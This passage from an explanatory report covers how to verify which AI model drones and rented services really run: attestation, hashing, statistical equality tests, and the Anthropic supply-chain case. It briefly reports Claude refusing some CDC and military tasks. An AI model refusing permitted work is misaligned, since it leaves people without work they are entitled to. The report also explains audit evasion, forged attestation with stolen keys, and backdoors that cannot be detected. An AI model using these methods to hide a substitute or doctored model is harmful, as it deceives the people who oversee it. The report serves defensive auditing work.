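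On NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that well-configured confidential inference reduced throughput by about 1–3%, while the loss with standard software could be 30–40%. Most of the difference comes from how often the processor sends work to the GPU. Sending one task took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test that imitated one step of text generation, with about 181 tasks, confidential mode increased the time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software bundled the tasks, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. Confidential mode reduced training throughput on eight GPUs by 10–13%, because the GPUs exchange much more encrypted data.

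Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in a low number. They didn't measure how long attestation and startup take, or test whether the protection holds.

Results for the older H100 GPU vary. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a throughput loss of 4–8%, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that the first piece of text arrived 21.8% later in confidential mode for one model and 27.8% later for another. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5% relative to ordinary mode, though they report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the confidential figure. They ran the tests with Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved startup software, switched off, so their setup is unsuitable for an army.

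Attestation itself seems to add little overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026) added an attestation layer to a confidential virtual machine and found no further slowdown when running an 8-billion-weight language model.

### Memory faults after loading

Radiation or a failing memory chip can flip a bit in the weights after the drone has loaded them. An attacker can sometimes flip bits deliberately with a *Rowhammer* attack, in which a program disturbs bits in parts of memory that it has no permission to change. *GPUHammer* (2025) presents the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory and reports that the flipped bits reduced models' accuracy by up to 80%. Rowhammer attacks generally require the attacker to run a program on the same hardware, but not to have physical access to it. A server shared with other users is therefore more exposed than a drone that runs only approved software.

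The damage from a flipped bit depends on how the computer stores the weight. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.3741 into about 24,500. In the drone's 8-bit format, a flip can't change a weight nearly as much, because at a scale of 0.01 every possible value lies between −1.28 and 1.27. However, a flip in one of the scales would affect a whole block of weights.

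A fault that changes the weights in memory does not change the hash of the file on disk or the startup record. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit errors, and the drone could also hash the weights in memory at intervals. A three-second hash every ten minutes would use 0.5% of the processor's time. If the software rearranges the weights as it loads them, the army needs a second reference hash for the copy in memory.

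Alternatively, the drone could run a few stored test images and compare the scores with the expected ones. This exercises the whole network, but it will miss a fault that doesn't change those scores. An intruder who controls the operating system could defeat either check by making the drone report the expected answer.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on the trusted execution environments in server processors. Each requires physical access to the server's memory.

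| Attack | Effect | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | reads and changes memory protected by Intel's SGX | under $50 |
| WireTap | extracts attestation keys from SGX | about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | extracts attestation keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP | under $1,000 |

SGX is an older Intel technology. The costs of the first two attacks come from eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, and the cost of TEE.fail comes from The Hacker News (2025). Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail works on newer servers with DDR5 memory and that the attacker also has to control the operating system.

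Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report that lists every approved hash while the machine runs a doctored model. The TEE.fail researchers, quoted in The Hacker News, say the keys also let an attacker get around NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads with no trusted environment. Some of the keys came from fully updated machines that still had trusted status.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) both treat these attacks as outside what the companies' products are meant to protect against, and AMD says it doesn't plan a fix. In its response to the two earlier attacks, Intel says that its usual memory encryption doesn't protect integrity against someone with physical access, though some newer processors have an optional mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM.

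Schneier objects that these environments are supposed to protect against physical access. That is a fair objection for cloud customers, who want protection from an operator with access to the machines. If the army guards its own server room, Intel's narrower promise may be enough.

A drone can crash behind enemy lines, where the enemy may have months to extract its key. With that key, they could build a machine that identifies itself as drone 117 and falsely reports that it is running the approved model. Each drone should have its own key, because if all 200 shared one, a single capture would make every drone's report worthless. The army should remove a drone's key from its list of trusted keys as soon as the drone goes missing. A recovered drone needs a hands-on inspection, and probably a new computer, before it goes back into service.

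The researchers attacked server processors, so their results don't show how well a drone's chip would resist attack. The army would have to test that chip separately. But in a hangar, the auditor also has physical access, and can remove the drone's storage and read it on their own computer without relying on the drone's report about its files.

### When the auditor has no file

Suppose the headquarters rents a language model that runs on the contractor's servers. The army sends text and gets text back, so it has nothing to hash. The contractor could replace the model overnight, and parties have already disputed in court whether a vendor could alter a deployed military model. The contractor could offer remote attestation. If it doesn't, the army can compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy.

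Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, and collects several answers from each because language models usually pick words partly at random. The test then computes

D = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

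where similarity is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. For example, if answers agree at 20 positions on average within each group, but at only 17 between the groups, D = 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. To decide whether 6 is too large to be chance, the auditor compares the reference copy with itself many times and sets a threshold that honest samples exceed only 5% of the time.

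Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. The test's median *power*, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% on quantized or watermarked models. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each, and the test flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two of 31 honest services would fail by chance, so most of the differences were probably real. These differences weren't necessarily fraud, since a badly implemented setting can also change the answers.

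An army without a copy of the weights could save a set of the model's answers when it accepts the model and compare later answers with them. This can show that the model has changed, but not whether it was the right model to begin with.

### How a provider can evade the tests

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish text from full-precision models and text from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 training samples from each version. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test also detected 8-bit copies of the smaller models less than 20% of the time. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either, because a hidden instruction can make it give another name.

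A provider can also mix the two models, sending only some requests to the cheaper one, or recognize the auditor's prompts and answer those with the genuine model. The auditor should therefore use prompts that look like ordinary traffic and send them from ordinary accounts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that works better against mixing. The test compares each answer from the service with about 100 from a local copy of the genuine model and checks where it ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

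Honest providers make the problem harder, because they use different settings for randomness and repetition and may add their own instructions to each prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for these differences. It uses the claimed model to score how surprising each answer is:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / typical spread

A change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. The method therefore adjusts for the overall shift, then counts the answers that score above 3. It compares that count with a threshold from simulated audits of honest providers.

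With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting it never detected the substitute, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. That substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. When another company served that same release, the method detected it 69% of the time.

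Under the same calibration, neither Gao and colleagues' test nor the rank test ever detected the 10% substitution. But *API-TAIL* used its own adaptations of both tests and compared them only on short answers, so an independent comparison might give a different result.

A service that passes Gao and colleagues' test may still be running another model, because the test covers only the sampled answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, makes this point about its own use of the test. If a model behaves differently only after a rare trigger phrase, a few hundred ordinary prompts are unlikely to reveal the difference.

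### Checking the computation behind an answer

An auditor can learn more from each answer if the provider cooperates. The simplest check would be to repeat the computation and compare the text, but rounding differences on GPUs can change the text even when the model is the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, gave 80 different answers.

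Their method allows for this noise. The provider and the auditor agree on a random seed, so both add the same random numbers to the model's scores for each possible next token. The model then outputs the token with the highest total. Suppose the auditor's copy gives "tank" a total of 2.4, "truck" 2.3 and "boat" 1.1. If the provider's answer has "truck", the gap is only 0.1, and rounding could explain it. If it has "boat", the gap of 1.3 is suspicious. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens because a single gap is weak evidence.

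With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the full-precision model almost perfectly within 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Detecting lower precision in the model's working memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the basic version could reliably detect a slightly wrong randomness setting when both sides used the same setup, but not when the auditor had to allow for several types of GPU.

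A second version compares compressed records of the network's internal values, and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy of the model. *TOPLOC* (2025) introduced an earlier method of this kind. The provider has to modify its software to record the values, and a match shows only that the model could have processed the text. A provider could generate the text some other way and then run it through the right model to get matching values.

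*Zero-knowledge proofs* give the strongest guarantee. They let a provider prove mathematically that it did a computation correctly without revealing the weights, but they are very slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-weight model, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, on top of about 23 days of preparation.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the model's layers, and covers models of up to 70 billion weights. Its hashes identify the main weights and their scaling data, but the tokenizer, the rules for choosing each token and the software version need a separate record, such as the manifest.

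## How would an auditor check models in military service?

The army owns its 200 drones, so its auditor can read their files directly instead of judging the model by its answers. The auditor has to find out which model each drone carries and explain why any drone carries the wrong one.

### Auditing the drones

The auditor first gets the baseline manifest from the army's configuration office, which filed it when the army accepted the model. A manifest from the contractor's installation disk or from a drone can't serve as the baseline, because someone could have replaced it along with the weights. The auditor also needs a list, by serial number, of the release each drone should carry, since the army may be partway through an update.

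A technician then switches off a drone and removes its storage. The auditor connects the storage to their own computer through a *write blocker*, a device that lets a computer read a disk but not change it, and hashes every file in the model's folder. If the storage is soldered to the board, as it is on some small computers, the auditor can try to start the drone's computer from an external memory card so that the drone's own software doesn't run during the check.

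The hashing tool should come from the army or another independent party. Before using it, the auditor runs it on four test folders: a correct copy of the model, a copy with one flipped bit, a copy with a missing file and a copy with an extra file. The tool should pass the correct copy and reject the rest. For each drone, the auditor records the serial number, the date, the tool's version and all the hashes. A record of only "pass" would be little use to a later auditor who wants to know which model files the drone was carrying.

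Suppose 188 drones match their manifests and 12 don't. The auditor might sort the 12 like this:

| Drones | What the auditor finds | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | every file matches release 3, but the records say release 2 | an authorized update that nobody recorded | find the work order and correct the record |
| 3 | the weights and runtime library differ in the same way on all three, which have a newer chip | a device-specific build | get the signed manifest for that build, or repeat the conversion |
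| 1 | one bit of the threshold file has flipped | corruption | test the storage and reinstall the model |
| 1 | the label map is well formed but swaps "truck" and "tank" | tampering | ground the drone and keep the storage as evidence |

A match with release 3 shows that the army approved the files on the seven drones, but not that anyone approved installing them there. If the auditor can't find a work order, the update was unauthorized even though the model is genuine.

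The three drones with the newer chip need more care, because a contractor could describe almost any unexpected difference as a device-specific build. Before the audit, the army should therefore ask for a separate manifest for each type of chip. Some files, such as each camera's calibration data, should differ on every aircraft. Each drone needs its own record of these files, or all 200 would fail the audit.

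The last two diagnoses could be wrong. A saboteur might flip a single bit in the threshold file to make the change look like an accident. If the storage gives the same hash every time and has no other errors, the auditor should be more suspicious. A technician may have swapped the labels, thinking they were correcting a mistake. The auditor should check the other drones that the same crew maintains, and the army should treat any reports the aircraft has made since it last passed a check as doubtful.

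### How many drones to check

If the drones are spread across several bases, the auditor may be able to reach only some of them. Let N be the number of drones in the fleet, m the number with altered files, and k the number the auditor picks at random. The chance of finding at least one altered drone is

P = 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered drone.

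With 4 altered drones among 200 and 40 checked, the fraction simplifies to

(160 × 159 × 158 × 157) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.41

so the auditor has about a 59% chance of finding one. The table gives some other cases.

| Altered drones | 40 checked | 105 checked | 200 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 52.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 59% | 95% | 100% |
| 20 | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% |

A clean sample of 40 drones does not rule out altered files elsewhere in the fleet. The sample would have a 95% chance of catching an altered file only if at least 13 drones had one, so a dozen affected drones could plausibly go undetected. But if the contractor had shipped the same altered file to the whole fleet, checking one drone would be enough to find it.

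The formula is valid only if the auditor chooses the drones at random. If crews choose which aircraft to present, they may leave out those with incomplete records, which are more likely to have the wrong model installed. Hashing is quick, so most of the work is in reaching the drones. The army could avoid most of that work by having crews hash the model on each drone during routine maintenance, with independent auditors repeating a random sample of the checks.

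### When hash checks failed in the field

US election officials have used hash checks on voting machines for years. In 2020, Texas examined machines from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest US supplier of vote-counting equipment, and found problems that could easily arise with drones. One of the state's examiners was Brian Mechler, an engineering scientist at the University of Texas at Austin.

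Mechler's *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.0.0* (2020) reports on an examination in January 2020. DCReport's *State Election Officials Have Known for Years* quotes him as finding "a few issues with the hash verification procedure". His *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0* (2020) covers a later version, which he examined in August.

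Zetter reports in *Voting's Hash Problem* that Mechler found ES&S's hash verification tool didn't always work correctly. ES&S employees also ran some of the checks, and one Texas examiner objected to letting the company verify its own software. An auditor who accepts a contractor's tool and lets the contractor's staff run it has to trust the contractor to build the tool correctly and run it properly.

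The reference files were also a problem. On September 2, twelve days after the August examination, Pinney (2020), in *Additional Examiner Questions*, relayed a message from an examiner who was still working through the hash verification and lacked some items. Pinney was writing to the person who had supplied the exam files, including a folder of hashes, on USB drives. The comparison should take minutes, and the army could prevent such delays by requiring a complete manifest before it schedules an audit.

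WhoWhatWhy attributes at least one mismatch to an uncertified installation method, and links it to an investigation by the federal Election Assistance Commission. Such a method can leave a machine with files that no approved record describes, even without corruption or an attack. The drone's baseline should therefore include the installation procedure as well as the files.

Aircraft have carried separately loaded software for decades. An airliner's computer typically checks a new software part against a short check value before accepting it. The usual kind catches accidental damage but not deliberate changes, so newer systems add signatures.

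Neither check helps if the installer leaves something out. In May 2015, an Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on a test flight, killing four of the six people on board. Press reports at the time said that someone had accidentally wiped calibration data from the control computers of three of its four engines during software installation. A hash of the control program alone might well have matched. An auditor comparing the installed files with a manifest that also listed the calibration data would have found it missing.

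### What the rules require

A new instruction from the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, comes close to requiring such checks. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), or DoW Instruction 8430.01, took effect on September 8, 2026. It applies to all of the department's software, including software in national security systems, except for research and prototypes that haven't moved into acquisition or use.

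The relevant provisions are:

- **Evidence for operation (3.5.a):** machine-readable evidence of components, build integrity and security must support all software on the department's networks and systems.
- **Provenance (3.5.c):** the build process must produce a verifiable history of the software and a "cryptographically verifiable chain of custody".
- **Signatures (3.5.i):** anyone assessing third-party software must consider whether it comes with protections such as signed releases and support for reproducible builds.
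- **Model versions (3.6.f):** software teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software".

The provenance rule is the most useful one for the drones. In practice, a cryptographic chain of custody needs hashes and signatures, although the rule doesn't name an algorithm. The department's Chief Information Officer will define the evidence formats separately. Until then, a contractor could satisfy the rule's wording with records that don't let an auditor check an individual drone.

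The signature provision is weaker because it lists signatures as something to consider, not as a requirement. The rule on model versions is in a part of the instruction about using AI to develop software, so it clearly covers a coding assistant that wrote the drone's navigation program but may not cover the vehicle-recognition network on board. The army's contract should say that the provenance rule applies to the weights and every other file in the manifest.

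The U.S. Department of War requires measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability. The department's components must verify the results before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. An auditor could use the manifest's hash to link each benchmark result to a particular model. Without that link, the auditor might see that accuracy had dropped but not whether someone had changed the model.

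Two other US texts are less specific about delivered models. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to develop a security framework for AI, covering risks such as poisoned data and tampering, and to apply it to contractors. The act leaves the detailed measures to the framework. In May 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published voluntary guidance on AI data security. It recommends hashes and digital signatures, but mainly for the data that developers use to train and run AI systems.

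### A new model every few weeks

The traditional audit assumes that a design changes slowly. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The target mostly affects commercial language models, not a custom recognizer like the drone's, but an army could set a similar one for any model.

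If the developer releases a new model every two months, the army has to approve six baselines a year, each with its own manifest, conversion records and test results. A developer can fix an ordinary program by changing a few files, but a newly trained model usually has new values for almost all its weights. Little of the evidence for the old weights applies to the new ones, so the functional tests probably take up most of the 30 days.

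An annual audit would cover only one of the six versions released each year. If each release takes 30 days to reach every drone, the fleet will have a mix of two approved versions for about 180 days a year. During those periods, an auditor who compares every drone with the newest manifest will report many false mismatches.

The army should therefore check a drone's model whenever it changes instead of on a fixed schedule. The installation software could verify the signature, hash the files after copying them, and record the result under the drone's serial number. Independent auditors would then sample the fleet during each rollout and look for drones whose hashes don't match their installation records. The army would also have to withdraw approval from old releases promptly, or a drone that missed three updates would still pass.

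### The dispute over Claude

In 2026, the Department of War and the AI company Anthropic went to court in a dispute that depended partly on whether a developer can change a model after delivery. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude language models since 2024. In late 2025, the department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

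On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal designations on March 3. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the four-page memorandum behind the decision, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

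Anthropic replied that it only supplies the model. It said that once the department or its contractor has deployed Claude, the model is static, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before approving it for use.

The district court ruled on August 27. By then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a way into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The court found that the record contained no description of a technical means for the backdoors or the interference, and that nobody had rebutted Anthropic's evidence. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process,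 and misused the supply chain law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252.

But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) describes as a separate authority from § 3252. Anthropic challenged the second designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

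The two laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 refers to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that § 4713 covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks, regardless of the company's motive.

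The appeals court did not find that Anthropic could secretly access a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned that claim. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) says Henderson argued in dissent that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. That argument would agree with the majority on the central issue, so the word "not" is probably missing from the summary.

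Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands for now, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defense contractors to keep complying with it.

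### What a hash could have settled

Some of the department's concerns were about whether the files could change, and others were about how the model behaves.

| Concern | Could a hash settle it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic changes Claude during an operation | it could show whether the files changed | access controls that prevent a change |
| Claude degrades as Anthropic adds new data | it could show whether the weights changed | regular tests on current tasks |
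| Anthropic supplies an unwanted update | it could reveal the new version | a rule that only approved versions may run |
| Claude contains hidden biases or backdoors | no | behavioral tests and research on the weights |
| Training makes Claude refuse military tasks | no | tests with the department's own tasks |
| Anthropic is hostile to the department | no | a judgment about the company |

To check the claim about changes during an operation, the department or its cloud provider could have recorded the manifest's hash at acceptance and again before and after each operation. Matching hashes would support Anthropic's account, and the department wouldn't have to take the company's word for it. The comparison would have to cover the system prompt and software settings as well as the weights. Since the department used Claude through partner companies' platforms, it would also have had to trust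 the partners' measurements or ask for hardware attestation.

A hash log would show only that the recorded files were the same at the times they were checked, not that Anthropic was unable to change them. To rule out interference between checks, the department would need to know who could write to the servers. It could also configure the servers to load only models whose manifests it had approved. Anthropic could then still offer updates, but none would run without the department's consent.

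Matching hashes also wouldn't rule out degradation. If the weights are the same, Claude hasn't learned anything new, but its results can still get worse because its tasks have changed. For example, an analyst might start asking about equipment that didn't exist when Anthropic trained the model.

One incident in the case may have been largely a question of which model the agency used. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The district court explains that the CDC was using the general commercial model, not Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. A record of the exact model would have shown immediately that the refusals weren't evidence about Claude Gov, but it couldn't have shown which prompts Claude Gov would refuse.

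The judges' concerns at the May hearing were mostly about behavior. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Checking a hash can't resolve either concern, and the hash would still match if Anthropic had trained a backdoor into Claude before delivery.

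## How far does a matching hash vouch for behavior?

A matching hash can show that earlier tests apply to a model, but not what the model will do. If the file on a drone has the same bytes as the file the army tested, the drone carries the model that produced the test results.

### When test results carry over

Suppose the army worries that its drones will report ambulances as tanks. It tests the 50 MB file on 3,000 images of ambulances, chosen independently from the conditions it expects in service, and the network never makes that mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is

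(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

At a failure rate of p = 0.1%, the probability of a clean run is about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely, so the army can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

A matching hash extends this bound to all 200 drones. Unlike two radios from the same production line, their weights files are identical, so the army doesn't have to repeat the 3,000 trials on each aircraft. But an ambulance that fools one drone will fool any other drone that films it in the same way. If the fleet films 10,000 ambulances a month, the bound also allows up to about ten false reports.

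The bound carries over only under the same conditions, and a hash covers few of them:

| Condition | What could change | Would the manifest's hash change? |
|---|---|---|
| same inputs | snow, or a new type of ambulance | no |
| same runtime | a new version of the library | yes |
| same runtime | a new chip that rounds differently | not if the files stay the same |
| same surrounding system | a different lens, or an operator who no longer checks the reports | no |

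"Same inputs" means the same mix of situations, not the same images. If the army tested only in summer, the 3,000 trials give no bound on the failure rate in snow. The trials must also be independent. If the images are video frames of only 30 ambulances, the test is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and 30 clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

In this argument, the hash shows only that the files are identical. If the network had made 300 mistakes in the 3,000 trials, a match would be equally good grounds for expecting a failure rate of about 10% across the fleet. If nobody had tested the file, a match would show only that all the drones carry the same untested file. The army can be practically certain that two files are identical and still have only 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

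### The same behavior with a different hash

Two weights files with different hashes can still compute the same function. A network with two hidden units shows how:

y = 4·f(2x₁ + x₂) + 5·f(x₁ − 3x₂)

Here f replaces negative values with zero. The weights file holds six numbers: the two input weights of each unit, followed by the two output weights. The table shows what happens when someone edits the file.

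| Weights file | Edit | Output for (4, 1) | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, −3, 4, 5 | none | 41 | 12 |
| 1, −3, 2, 1, 5, 4 | the two units swap places | 41 | 12 |
| 4, 2, 1, −3, 2, 5 | the first unit's input weights double and its output weight halves | 41 | 12 |
| 2, 1, 1, −3, 4, 500 | one output weight changes | 536 | 12 |

All four files have different hashes, but the first three compute the same function for every input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rules behind the second and third rows. Reordering a layer's hidden units never changes its function, although in a wider layer rounding can change the last digit of the output. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the function either if f works like the one here. A layer of 256 units has more than 10⁵⁰⁶ orders, so one function can have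 an enormous number of valid hashes. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), such symmetries explain a significant part of the redundancy in networks' weights.

In the fourth row, the edit has no effect unless x₁ is more than three times x₂. A tester who only tried inputs like (1, 1) would never notice it. If the network never receives an input like (4, 1) in service, the edit never changes its output.

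Weights in large models also differ greatly in importance. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that a few "super weights" are critical to two OLMo language models. In Gemma-2-9B-it, setting the largest weights to zero did no harm. An auditor therefore can't judge the importance of a changed weight from its size alone.

If the hashes don't match, the test results no longer carry over automatically, although the drone may still behave the same way. The army then has to test the new file or show that the two files compute the same function. This is easy to show for swapped units if the contractor says which ones it swapped.

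### Does ordinary software have the same gap?

A software engineer could object that all of this applies to ordinary programs too. The hash of a flight control program doesn't show whether the program works. Recompiling it with a new date stamp changes the hash but not the behavior, while changing a single character could crash the aircraft.

The objection is right about hashes, but harmless differences are easier to deal with in software. Liu and Tsai explain that much of the variation between software builds comes from details such as timestamps and file paths, which developers can standardize. When two honest conversions of a model differ, they may differ in the weights themselves, and an auditor can't simply strip those differences out.

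The auditor of a program can also read its source code, where a single line, like the camera's 70 °C limit, can settle a question about every possible input. An auditor with the drone's weights can compute its exact output for any image they have, but can't find a rule that covers all ambulances. For untested images, they have to rely mostly on statistics.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring their neutron signatures. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that a model's weights and code give no comparable sign of whether it will, for example, escalate a conflict. It adds that research into networks' inner workings has yet to produce findings that the whole field accepts.

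Still, code and weights differ in readability only in degree. The two-unit network above is easy to read, and a programmer can write code that nobody can follow. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied how well a defender can detect *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that appear only on a chosen trigger, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). In their setup, an attacker changes a function's answer on one randomly chosen input and on very few others. A defender then sees the function and a single input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

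They proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can succeed for programs in general, because an attacker can scramble a program without changing what it does. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, they found a fast defense that works when all inputs are equally likely. The defender's success depends on how much usable structure the program has, and some ordinary programs have very little.

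The difference is large enough to change the audit procedure, though. An army can reject source code that its reviewers can't follow and ask the contractor for a clearer version, but nobody has a clearer version of a model's weights.

### When the baseline was bad from the start

If the network learned from wrongly labeled or poisoned images, a perfect audit will only confirm that all 200 drones have the same fault.

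Random tests are unlikely to find a backdoor. If one ordinary image in 10 million contains the trigger, 3,000 random images have a 0.03% chance of including it. The 0.1% bound can still be correct, because it describes the average over ordinary images. But an enemy who knows the trigger can put it in front of the camera whenever they like, and then the inputs no longer match those in the test.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on sample customers and finds it accurate. The company then sells a service that tells customers how to change their applications slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model always approves them.

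### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

In the theorem, a malicious trainer produces a classifier h and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that h classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h from a classifier that an honest trainer would have produced. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

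Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate results for two kinds of detector:

| What the detector can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| answers to its own queries (black-box) | any classifier | one-way functions exist |
| the architecture, all the weights and the training data (white-box) | two types of network with one hidden layer | certain lattice or graph problems are hard |

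The black-box result uses digital signatures, which also protect the drone's manifest. The trainer adds a signature check to the model, and only an input with a valid signature triggers the backdoor. A tester without the private key has practically no chance of producing such an input. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption, so an army that trusts signed manifests already accepts it. However, the construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who examines the model's internals.

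The main white-box result is for *Random Fourier Features*, a method that keeps a first layer of random numbers fixed and trains only the output layer. The trainer chooses numbers that look random but all react to one secret change in the input. Distinguishing them from honestly random numbers is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids) that also underlie newer forms of encryption. The second white-box construction uses hidden units that replace negative values with zero, and it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a small, fully connected group of points added to a large random network.

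In both white-box constructions, the trainer uses the right procedure and data and tampers only with the random numbers. A signed training record could therefore be correct about the script and the images and still describe a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers. For the drone, the army could choose the random seed and have a training service it trusts confirm that the run used that seed.

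The white-box results don't cover the drone's network if it has many layers and training adjusts all of them, as is usual. They also don't mean that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors from poisoned data would probably leave traces that statistical methods can find. The theorem also applies to an attacker who can change the input's numbers directly. An enemy in the field would have to produce the right pixels with paint or cloth, which is probably much harder.

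But the theorem does limit what an auditor can promise, because a method guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice.

### What later work changed

Some later papers extended the theorem to networks closer to those in use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover networks with many layers. Their guarantee holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power, which would gain almost nothing from examining the weights. It requires three things:

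- The first layer consists of fixed random numbers and compresses the input.
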